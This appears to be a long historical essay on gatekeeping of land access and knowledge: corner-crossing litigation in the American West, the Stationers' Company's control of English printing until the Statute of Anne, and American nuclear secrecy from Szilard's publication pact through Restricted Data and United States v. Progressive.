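Almost nobody now drives herds across the checkerboard, but hunters and hikers want to use the public squares. These squares touch each other only at corners, where private squares also meet. Corner-crossing means stepping diagonally from one public square to another without setting foot on private land. The mapping company onX estimated in 2022 that 8.3 million acres of public land in the United States are "corner-locked", according to WTOP News' *Public land groups sue Montana Fish, Wildlife and Parks over corner-crossing position* (2026).

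Iron Bar Holdings owns a 50-square-mile ranch at Elk Mountain, Wyoming. Its land surrounds most of 27 public parcels, which together cover 11,000 acres and are full of elk. Iron Bar's employees told suspected trespassers to leave, even those on public land. At one corner the company had put up two signposts with a chain between them.

In 2020, three hunters from Missouri got past the posts by holding on to them and swinging around. They returned with a fourth man in 2021 and used a steel ladder to climb over the corner without touching anything. Iron Bar's staff drove vehicles across public land to scare the elk away. The sheriff's office and the state wildlife department declined to act, so the ranch manager went to the local prosecutor, who charged the men with criminal trespass. A jury acquitted them. Iron Bar also sued them for $9 million, the amount it said its property had lost in value.

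The Tenth Circuit ruled for the hunters in March 2025. It concluded that stepping across the corner was a trespass on Iron Bar's property, even though it did no damage, because under Wyoming law a landowner also owns the air above the land. But it held that the 1885 Act overrides state trespass law where enforcing that law would shut people out of public land completely, since "No trespassing" signs and lawsuits could enclose public land just as a fence could.

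The Wyoming Stock Growers Association, which represents ranchers, supported Iron Bar and argued that a landowner who held a grazing lease on the public squares should be exempt from the Act. The court answered that a grazing lease does not give the holder title to the land.

Iron Bar's best argument was that letting the hunters cross would take its property without compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, and in 2021 the Supreme Court had held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms was a taking. The Tenth Circuit thought the argument had some force and admitted that the hunters' right worked much like a limited easement, a right to cross someone else's land. But it was bound by its own 1988 decision that a landowner who can no longer keep people off public land has lost nothing, because he never had that power.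 The ruling covers only people on foot who do not touch private land. The government still cannot build a road across a private square without paying, under a 1979 Supreme Court decision.

Iron Bar Holdings emphasized the admission about an easement in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 20, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Iron Bar Holdings, LLC v. Cape* (2025). Corner-crossing is therefore lawful in the six states of the Tenth Circuit, but there is no national ruling.

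Wyoming then tried to write the rule into state law. An 85-word bill passed the state House 47 to 15 in February 2026 but failed in the Senate in March (MidCurrent, *Wyoming's Corner-Crossing Bill Dies in Senate as Montana Eyes 2027*, 2026). Senators had proposed competing amendments about unmarked corners, state land, and who must verify that a crossing point is valid. Hunters can still cross, but deputies handling complaints have no state statute to consult.

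In Montana, where about 871,000 acres are corner-locked, the state wildlife agency says corner-crossing is illegal. Montana is in the Ninth Circuit, whose federal appeals court upheld a fence in 1914 partly because its owner had not meant to enclose government land, whereas the Tenth Circuit considers the owner's intention irrelevant. Two public-access groups sued the agency in May 2026, a day after the lieutenant governor told a legislative committee that landowners own the airspace at the corner. She acknowledged that no court had tested her view, according to Outdoor Life's *Most Montanans Support Corner Crossing*. In late September, a Democratic state representative writing in Flathead Beacon's *The Montana Legislature Should Affirm Corner-crossing on Public Lands* (2026) asked the legislature to settle the matter, but it does not meet in regular session until 2027.

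Some Montana landowners have threatened to leave the programs that open their land to the public. If they did, hunters could gain the right to step across a corner but lose permission to use much larger areas of private land. The 1885 Act would not prevent this, because it protects access to public land and does not require landowners to open their own.

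## The Stationers' Company and control of the printing press

The Stationers' Company was the London guild of booksellers, bookbinders and printers. For most of the period from 1557 to 1695, nobody could lawfully print a book for sale in England without belonging to it or holding a grant from the Crown. The government thought the printing press dangerous and delegated authority over it to the Company through a royal charter, later backed by a royal court and Parliament.

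### The charter of 1557

With a printing press, one workshop could secretly produce hundreds of copies of a text the authorities wanted to suppress. Tudor rulers expected religious dissent to lead to rebellion. Mary I, a Catholic, complained in the preamble to the Stationers' charter that heretical books were appearing daily and moving her subjects to disobedience. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, worried about Puritan attacks on her church and Catholic books such as an English New Testament published at Rheims in 1582. In 1581 Parliament made it punishable by death to print false and seditious matter that defamed the queen or encouraged rebellion.

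The guild dated from 1403. Mary's charter made it a corporation and barred outsiders from printing for sale unless the Crown licensed them. The ban was unusual because London custom generally let members of one guild work in another's trade. According to *world book heritage 39a press control* (2020), the charter covered 97 freemen, or full members. It allowed the Company to search premises and imprison offenders for up to three months, and the Company split the fines with the Crown.

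Under the Company's own rules, a member who wanted to publish a book needed a license from its wardens and had to enter the title in its register. In December 1557 the Company fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without the wardens' license. Entering a title gave the member the sole right to print the book, with no time limit, which historians call stationers' copyright. Authors could not hold this right because they were not members.

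The wardens' license settled who owned a title. Approving a book's contents was a separate matter, which Elizabeth gave to church commissioners in 1559.

Many historians have seen the 1557 charter as a bargain in which the Stationers agreed to police the press in return for a monopoly. The Stationers' Company still attributes the charter to Mary's wish to control a "potentially subversive new technology". Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts this account. The guild had already asked Henry VIII for a charter in 1542, without success. Mary issued another proclamation against heretical books a year after granting the charter, so she can't have relied on the Company alone. Elizabeth then confirmed the charter with its praise of Catholic doctrine still in it, which would be strange if its main purpose had been to suppress Protestant books. Between 1557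 and 1571, the register recorded official approval for only about 50 of some 1,600 entries.

Deazley's account fits the early years better. The guild wanted ordinary commercial privileges, and the language about heresy probably helped it get them.

### Patents on the best-selling books

The Crown also granted patents, exclusive rights to print particular kinds of book. In 1577 no more than ten stationers controlled the most profitable ones. John Jugge, the Queen's Printer, had Bibles and official documents, Richard Tottell had law books, and John Day had the ABC and the catechism, from which children learned reading and religion. James Roberts and Richard Watkins shared the almanacs. The composer William Byrd held the patent for printed music and ruled paper. Francis Flower, who was outside the printing trade, held the patent for the standard Latin grammar and leased it out for £100 a year.

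That August, printers without patents complained that these grants would ruin them and their families and raise the price of books. They estimated that the grants affected about 175 printers. Robert Bourne, whom Flower sued for printing the grammar, later said such men had almost nothing left to print except ballads and "toyes".

John Wolfe led a group who printed the patented books anyway. He maintained that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the queen commanded, and he went to prison for it in 1582. A government commission upheld the patents the next year, although the patent holders agreed to give up some titles for the benefit of the Company's poorer members. Wolfe then admitted his error, and the Company made him a member with a share in Day's patent, according to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008).

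The authorities approved of catechisms and Latin grammars, and the dispute was about who could sell them. The Company had the power to search for dangerous books, and it used that power to protect sales of these harmless ones too. In 1567 two of its searchers reported on unlawful books they had found among the stationers of York. Their list included 70 primers, a type of prayer book for which William Seres held the patent, but nothing that would have worried the queen's religious commissioners, according to a commentary in Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive.

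### The decree of 1586

In May 1586 the Company defended the patents in a petition to the Privy Council, the queen's chief advisers. It argued that the first printer of a book had to pay the author and bear other costs, while later printers could copy the text for nothing and sell it for less, so without patents nobody would print anything. It also argued that heresy and treason would spread if every man could print, but "if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". Deazley considers this the first time the Stationers presented themselves as guardians of the press.

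The security argument had some force. Officials could watch a few known workshops more easily than 200 scattered ones, and a printer with a valuable business had more to lose by breaking the law. But this was a reason to limit and inspect the trade, not to let John Day alone print the catechism. If officials had trusted three printers with the catechism, the public would have been no less safe and the book might have been cheaper.

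The Company got most of what it wanted in June, when the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, issued a decree on printing. Everyone with a press had to register it with the Company. The decree confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge. It also banned the use of presses set up in the previous six months until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought the number of printers had fallen far enough. The Company's wardens could now seize presses and type as well as books, and have the equipment melted or sawn to pieces. New books needed the approval of the archbishop and the bishop.

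The decree also banned printing anything contrary to the Company's own rules. Before 1586, a printer who copied another member's registered title broke a guild rule, and the Company might fine him. Afterward he could also face the Star Chamber. Bourne had asked that February for a common-law trial to decide whether the patents were valid, but the decree reaffirmed the queen's power to grant them before any court had tested it.

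### The decree of 1637

The Star Chamber issued a much longer decree in July 1637. Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* reprints its 33 articles. A bookseller who wanted to publish a history of recent English politics had to give two handwritten copies to a Secretary of State, who kept one so that nobody could secretly change the text after it was approved. Judges licensed law books, and church or university authorities licensed most other subjects. Once he had a license, the bookseller had to enter the title in the Company's register. Registration had been voluntary in practice, but the decree made it compulsory for every book.

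He then had to use one of twenty master printers named in the decree, apart from the king's and the universities' printers. Each had to give a £300 bond that he would print only licensed books. A master printer could keep two presses, or three if he had held high office in the Company. Only four founders could cast type. The Company's wardens could enter a printing house at any time and ask to see the license. If there wasn't one, they could seize the printed sheets and take the offenders to the archbishop or the bishop. Anyone who set up a press without being an authorized printer faced the pillory and a whipping through the streets of London.

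Other articles protected the trade more than the state. Ironmongers and haberdashers could no longer sell books, including Bibles and almanacs, unless they had served a seven-year apprenticeship in the book trade. The decree also banned imports of books in English, even harmless ones. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) quotes the literary historian Joseph Loewenstein, who judged that all but two of the decree's new provisions served the London stationers' monopolies. Harvey goes further, arguing that the state's direct attempts to regulate the press were mostly about trade. That seems too strong for 1637, since the Crown had its own reasons to want tighter licensing, but the Company and the Crown did find each other useful.

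The monopoly could also make security worse. In its decree, the Star Chamber blamed much of the secret printing in England on journeymen (trained printers who worked for a master) who could not find regular work. Limiting the number of masters and presses can only have made work scarcer for them. The Star Chamber therefore required a master printer to take on a journeyman even if he did not need one, and threatened wardens with prison if they refused to help unemployed journeymen find work.

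### Milton's *Areopagitica*

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 during its struggle with Charles I, and printing was free of censorship until Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. The poet John Milton had wanted to publish a tract in favor of divorce, but church authorities kept him from getting a license, according to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*. In 1644 he attacked the licensing order in a pamphlet, which he published without a license.

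Milton argued in *Areopagitica* (1644) that licensing could not achieve its purpose, because bad ideas also spread through talk, songs and example. A government that wanted to protect morals this way would have to license those too. A licenser had to be learned and wise, but such a person would soon tire of reading bad manuscripts. Milton also objected that licensing treated authors like schoolboys. Above all, he thought people needed to meet error in order to recognize truth, and he expected truth to win an open contest.

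Milton did not extend his tolerance to Catholicism. In a passage quoted by Macmillan, he also accepted that the state should watch published books and punish offending ones as it would criminals, but he objected to making authors get permission before publishing.

Milton's case against licensing did not depend on the existence of the Stationers' Company, and his complaint about the monopoly is separate and much shorter. Near the end of the pamphlet, he says he suspects that old patent holders in the book trade helped bring about the order of 1643 for their own advantage, while claiming to protect the Company's poor and each owner's right to his copy. Milton accepted that right but objected to its use as a pretext. His best-known line on monopoly, "Truth and understanding are not such wares as to be monopolized", is about censorship. In the same passage, which appears in Online Library of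 Liberty's *John Milton on the tyranny of government licensed printing*, he compares licensing knowledge to putting official marks on cloth and wool.

### The Licensing Act of 1662

Parliament kept licensing despite Milton's objections. After the monarchy returned in 1660, a group of printers who resented the booksellers' power within the Stationers' Company asked the king for a company of their own. They said this was the only way to prevent seditious printing, an argument the Stationers themselves had used in 1586. The printers' request failed.

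In 1662 Parliament restored much of the 1637 decree by passing the Licensing Act. British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing* gives the full text. The Act kept compulsory registration and the limits on presses, and master printers who died were not to be replaced until their number had fallen to twenty. The Company's wardens could still search and seize, but they had to bring a constable, and they now shared the power with the king's messengers. Offenders went before a justice of the peace. Nobody could search the house of a peer, or of anyone outside the book trade, without a special warrant.

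The Act allowed printing in York if an official licensed each book. Printers there could publish theology with the Archbishop of York's approval, but they could not print Bibles or any book belonging to a London stationer. The ban on Bibles protected the London trade. It can hardly have been a security measure, since the government trusted the same printers with theology.

Roger L'Estrange, whom the king made Surveyor of the Press in 1663, thought the Company should not enforce the Act, because he believed its own members, the printers and booksellers, were undermining control of the press. The Company had a clear interest in catching anyone who copied a member's book, but much less in catching a member who was making money from a banned one.

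### Locke and the end of licensing

Parliament had given the Act a two-year term, so it had to keep renewing the Act to keep it in force. The Act lapsed in 1679, and Parliament revived it in 1685. When it was up for renewal in 1693, the philosopher John Locke urged his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, to consider book buyers as well as booksellers. In 1694 Locke wrote a memorandum objecting to the Act point by point.

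Locke opposed censorship, arguing that people should be as free to print something as to say it, and should answer to the law afterward if it was illegal. But most of his anger was at the monopoly, as Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) points out. Locke complained that the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" controlled the Latin classics, printed them badly and charged too much for them. He thought it absurd for anyone alive to claim ownership of works by authors who had died before printing existed. For newer books, he suggested that the right should expire 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing, whereas Milton had objected to how stationers used their rights.

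The House of Commons rejected renewal of the Act in February 1695. The Lords tried to restore it, so Clarke took them a list of reasons against it. Most concerned restraint of trade and the Company's abuses, though the list also included the danger of oppression by a new licenser. Other reasons given were that the Act had failed in its purpose and that the ordinary courts could punish seditious writers. The Lords gave way on April 18, and the Act expired in May.

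EBSCO attributes the Act's lapse to deliberate inaction by the Commons, but the Commons had voted against renewal and then persuaded the Lords not to renew it. The time limit did help opponents, who never had to pass a law repealing the Act. Resentment of the monopoly, which had given the Stationers a reason to support censorship for more than a century, also helped to end censorship.

### The press after 1695

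The limits on where people could print and how many could do so ended when the Act did. Printers soon opened presses in provincial towns, including Bristol in 1695, and Norwich had its own newspaper by 1701. England's first daily paper, the *Daily Courant*, began in London in 1702. Newspaper sales eventually reached 44,000 copies a week, according to a thesis by Kazan. The number of London printers also grew, although there were probably well over twenty printing houses even before the limit ended.

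Books that challenged church doctrine appeared almost at once. Locke himself published *The Reasonableness of Christianity* in 1695, and John Toland's *Christianity Not Mysterious* followed in 1696. The authorities had been right that a freer press would produce more of what they called heresy. But what counted as heresy depended on who was in power. Mary had wanted to suppress Protestant books, and Elizabeth's government later hunted for Catholic ones.

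The state could still punish people for what they printed and tax their publications, but neither control required a publisher to get permission first. Publishing matter that brought the government into contempt remained a crime, called seditious libel, even if the matter was true. From 1712 a stamp duty made newspapers and pamphlets more expensive.

Punishment after publication was a reasonable substitute for licensing because heresy and sedition work by persuasion. Other writers can answer a bad pamphlet, and the government usually has time to act before it causes a revolt. Rebuttal and punishment would not help much after someone had used published instructions to build a weapon and kill thousands of people. The end of licensing is therefore poor evidence that governments can safely stop restricting physically destructive technologies.

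The Stationers' Company is evidence about relying on a gatekeeper that profits from the restriction. The Stationers enforced the rules that protected their income and asked for rules that went well beyond what security required. Critics have accused some drug makers of using safety rules against competitors in much the same way.

### The Statute of Anne

After 1695 the Stationers repeatedly asked Parliament to restore protection for their copyrights. At first they hoped Parliament would restore licensing, but later they argued that authors would stop writing if anyone could copy their work. Parliament responded with the Statute of Anne in 1710. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the author's rights, the sole right to print it for 14 years, with another 14 if the author was still alive. Owners of the rights to books already in print got 21 years.

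To enforce these rights through the statute's penalties, people still had to enter the title in the Company's register, but they no longer had to be members. The law also addressed some complaints about the old monopoly. People could ask the Archbishop of Canterbury or other officials to reduce a book's price if it was unreasonable, and publishers had to deliver nine copies of each book for libraries, according to a 1794 summary in Masonic Periodicals. London booksellers kept claiming permanent ownership of their older titles until the House of Lords rejected the claim in 1774.

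## Secrecy and private access in nuclear science

Physicists tried to restrict knowledge of nuclear fission before any government did. They had no legal power and relied on one another's agreement. The US government took control during the Second World War, and in 1946 Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly. Since 1954, private companies have been able to work in the field under federal license.

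### Szilard's attempt at a pact

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium nuclei by bombarding them with neutrons. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, they would start a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he patented his early ideas in Britain and persuaded the government there to keep the patent secret. A patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict how others used his work, but leading British physicists suspected he was after money.

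By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that he might soon cable a proposal to stop publishing. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

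Fermi and Szilard's teams had just found the same thing. They finished writing up their results on March 15, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to withhold the work. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and he asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing.

At the end of March, Szilard's circle proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted it would work.

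Joliot refused to join the pact to withhold publication. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If his team held back and others published, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, Smyth attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent in before all the Americans had joined. In his own cable, Joliot complained of a press report about the Washington group's work, which Szilard considered harmless.

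On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. The Columbia group had estimated two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5. The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect, and several in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Any one group could defeat the pact by publishing, a problem philosophers now call the unilateralist's curse. Szilard thought the Americans could still have gained an advantage by withholding their results, since they would have read Joliot's while he could not read theirs. But Columbia decided secrecy was hopeless, and its physicists published too.

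### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would impose secrecy. In April 1940, an admiral attending one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked. At Princeton, Louis Turner had written a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium. Turner agreed to wait after Szilard told him that Szilard's own paper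 was secret, implying that an official effort was under way when there was none.

Other scientists did not know there was anything to hide. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a report by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described, without recognizing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a way to organize the secrecy. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and become chairman of its research council's subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee mailed each paper to specialists for comment, then released or withheld it. A limited number of scientists could still read the withheld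 papers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually under their original dates. With France collapsing, the editors and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, accepted the plan. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on fission. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter and submitted two letters about it, which stayed unpublished until after the war. The *Physical Review* printed the plutonium papers in April 1946 (APS News, 2024).

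Breit's committee had a better claim to legitimacy than the Stationers' Company, because its restrictions also hurt its own members, whose careers depended on publishing, and most of the people it restricted had agreed to them. But the restrictions were harder on Anderson, a student without a published thesis, than on Fermi, who was already famous. Szilard recognized this problem and suggested paying young physicists extra for not publishing, perhaps from a special fund.

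### Did the silence help?

Weart thinks that withholding Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In experiments later in 1940, German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, an error they could have corrected with Fermi's figure had it been published. They turned to heavy water, which is very scarce, and never obtained enough of it.

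The Germans made their own error in measuring carbon, and American secrecy deprived them of a correction. Accounts of the episode often overstate the role of secrecy. The historian Mark Walker has also disputed how much the error mattered. Other German physicists suspected that impurities in the carbon had spoiled the result, and the army considered sufficiently pure carbon too expensive while it could get heavy water from Norway. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb.

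The secrecy itself gave the Soviet Union a clue about American research. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American journals and noticed that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet program. Soviet spies had already sent reports on British work, so his letter was not the only reason for the program that followed.

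Breit's committee could hide the details of a discovery, but not that scientists were keeping something secret. The details would have been more useful than that knowledge to a country already seeking a bomb. Flerov inferred that the Americans took the idea seriously, but he could not infer how to make it work.

### Restricted Data

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) is the main history of American nuclear secrecy. Scientists agreed to censor themselves to keep secrets from Hitler. Wellerstein writes, in a passage that Science for the People quotes, that this self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication". The Manhattan Project, the army's wartime program to build the atomic bomb, allowed most workers to know only what their own jobs required, so scientists had to keep secrets from their colleagues too.

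After the war, the government had to decide how much scientific information to release. Manley (1950), a physicist who helped run the declassification program, cites a committee that doubted concealing such information could contribute to national security "in any long term", though the committee accepted that some secrecy might be inevitable for the time being.

Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) through the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. The Act gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material, meaning material that can sustain a chain reaction, and of the plants that produced it. Companies such as General Electric could operate these plants as contractors but could not own them. The Act also barred patents on atomic weapons, which ruled out the method Szilard had first used to try to control his work.

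The Act's secrecy rules rested on a new legal category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, without an official having to classify it, so lawyers often call it "born secret". The definition made no exception for a physicist who worked with her own money and had never seen a government file. Anyone who passed Restricted Data to another person with the intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

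According to a book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the United States created the category of Restricted Data to protect its emerging nuclear monopoly. But spies had already passed wartime secrets to the Soviet Union, which ended the monopoly by testing a bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first American bombs. Britain continued on its own and tested a bomb in 1952.

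### The plan for an international gatekeeper

While Congress was debating the Act, the Truman administration proposed giving control of nuclear technology to an international body. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed the committee responsible for the proposal, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its panel of advisers. The panel included J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company.

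The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, started with the problem of dual use. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. If countries ran such plants themselves and only promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to detect when a lawful plant had switched to making bomb material. The report rejected this approach as unworkable and proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries and private firms could do safer work, such as medical research, under license. An inspector who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would then know that something was wrong without having to judge the owner's intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain little advantage and would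 alert everyone else.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did in June 1946. Baruch had changed it so that countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, after the controls were working.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. Its objection to Baruch's order was reasonable, because it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own program while the United States still had bombs, and would have lost its veto in a body where the United States usually had a majority. The American objection was also reasonable, because a ban without inspection would have depended on Stalin keeping his word. In December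 the UN commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

Baruch's demand on the veto gave the Soviet Union a convenient reason to refuse the plan, and some of the people who had drafted the plan resented the demand. Dropping it would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was already building a bomb, and neither the Soviet nor the American government would go without one while the other had one or might secretly build one. An international gatekeeper needed the trust of states that disagreed about who should give up power first.

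### Companies return under license

By 1954 the government's monopoly had become a handicap. The Soviet Union and Britain both had bombs, and the government wanted American industry to build power reactors at home and sell them abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under license from the AEC. The government kept ownership of the fuel, which companies had to borrow, until Congress changed the law in 1964.

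A company that wanted to design a reactor also needed information that was still secret. The AEC introduced access permits, which let firms such as utilities and engineering companies see Restricted Data relevant to their civilian business once their staff had security clearances and the firms had agreed to protect what they learned. This was a form of trusted access in which the state did the vetting. Curious citizens and foreign scientists had no comparable way to get the information.

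The 1954 Act kept the Restricted Data category, which still covered information from any source. Congress had given companies access to government secrets without settling what would happen when a company produced secrets of its own.

### KMS Fusion

Keith Brueckner was a physicist in California who believed that lasers could produce energy by fusion, the process that powers the sun. In 1968, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had sent him to a conference in the Soviet Union, where researchers discussed using lasers to heat fusion fuel. His calculations suggested that compressing the fuel would work much better. According to Scienceline, he took the idea to Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur. Siegel's company, KMS Industries, founded a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, to develop it.

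Hydrogen bombs also use fusion, and in 1969 AEC security officers told Brueckner that his work was classified and that he had to stop. By Brueckner's account in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he and Siegel appealed to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, eventually let the company proceed. Seaborg was the chemist whose plutonium papers were published after a five-year delay. Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought the AEC strict but fair. Wellerstein notes that Brueckner's letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

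KMS Fusion hired about 40 scientists and built its own laser in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Siegel raised money from investors, including an oil company. According to The New York Sun's *The Hottest Story Ever Told?*, KMS Industries announced that it could make a working fusion reactor within five years, and its stock soared. But KMS Fusion could not freely explain its main idea to investors or other scientists, because the AEC decided which details it could publish.

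The AEC also had laboratories working on laser fusion. Scientists at one of them, Livermore in California, published an article on compressing fuel with lasers in 1972, after the AEC had declassified the idea. Brueckner had no advance notice, and he was upset because the article contained things he could not have put in his own earlier papers. Like the Stationers' Company before it, the AEC enforced the restriction and competed with people subject to it. It could delay a rival's publication until its own scientists were ready, and KMS could not show whether it had done so.

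KMS had paid for its fusion experiments, but some of the knowledge behind them had come from the government, which strengthened the government's case. Brueckner had advised Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, in 1953, and he knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. He had also begun his fusion research under a government contract. One Los Alamos scientist accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied that but later accepted that his knowledge of bombs had in some way influenced his designs.

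In 1974 KMS announced that its laser had produced neutrons, a sign of fusion. By then the reactor was in trouble for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Fusion needed about a thousand times more laser energy than Brueckner had calculated. Brueckner left the company that year. Siegel collapsed while testifying to Congress in March 1975 and died. From 1976 KMS worked under government contract, according to GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978). The Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's weapons and research work, did not declassify parts of its own laser fusion program until December 1993, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

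KMS could own the laser, employ the scientists and apply for patents, but the state decided whether the research could continue and who could hear about it. The company could appeal only to the AEC itself.

The Australian company Silex Systems privately developed a laser process for enriching uranium, or raising the share of the type that sustains a chain reaction. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified details of the process as Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) first described this as the only time the government had classified private information in this way, then published a correction. Department officials had told FAS of at least one other laser process that had been classified, and a former head of classification recalled that some of KMS's technology had been classified long before. In 1972 the AEC had issued a public notice telling "any person" who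 demonstrated a new method of separating types of uranium to report it.

A company that discovers something dangerous cannot easily judge how much the discovery would help a foreign weapons program, because much of the relevant information is secret. This is a good reason to require the company to consult the government, but a weaker reason to leave the decision entirely to an agency that may be its competitor.

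### *United States v. Progressive*

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified files, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. The article explained in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland wanted to show that nuclear secrecy gave the public a false sense of security and kept it out of a necessary debate. The managing editor sent the text to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

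Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and on March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction forbidding publication. To his knowledge, it was the first time an American court had stopped a publication in this way. American courts call this kind of control prior restraint, and Milton had attacked it in 1644.

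In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) set out both sides' arguments. The magazine's lawyers said that everything in the article was already available to anyone who looked hard enough, and that a free country at peace could not suppress speech on the basis of conjecture. The government replied that some of the central ideas had never appeared in print. Even if the pieces had been published, it argued, combining them could reveal something that none revealed alone. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the first atomic bombs, supported the government in a sworn statement.

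Warren sided with the government. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get there sooner. He also cited a "disparity of risk" between his two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct that, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

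That reasoning alone would justify suppressing almost anything, because a large enough catastrophe outweighs any loss of speech if its likelihood is ignored. Warren did require some evidence of likelihood, and he found that the article would speed up the spread of the weapon. He relied heavily for that finding on officials and on scientists who had worked with them. He considered appointing experts to advise the court but decided they would only add to the opinions on both sides.

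He offered the parties a panel of mediators with two weapons scientists and two journalists, an idea that came from the Federation of American Scientists, but they did not agree to it. The federation also foresaw that other fields, such as genetic engineering, might one day produce knowledge too dangerous to publish.

The injunction stopped the magazine's staff from discussing the article's contents or confirming what others had found. Erwin Knoll, the editor, complained in a talk recorded by MPR (1979) that this made it hard even to explain the case in public. He described a Milwaukee reporter who had gone to public libraries to see what was available. The magazine's supporters discovered that Los Alamos had kept two sensitive reports on the open shelves of its library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake.

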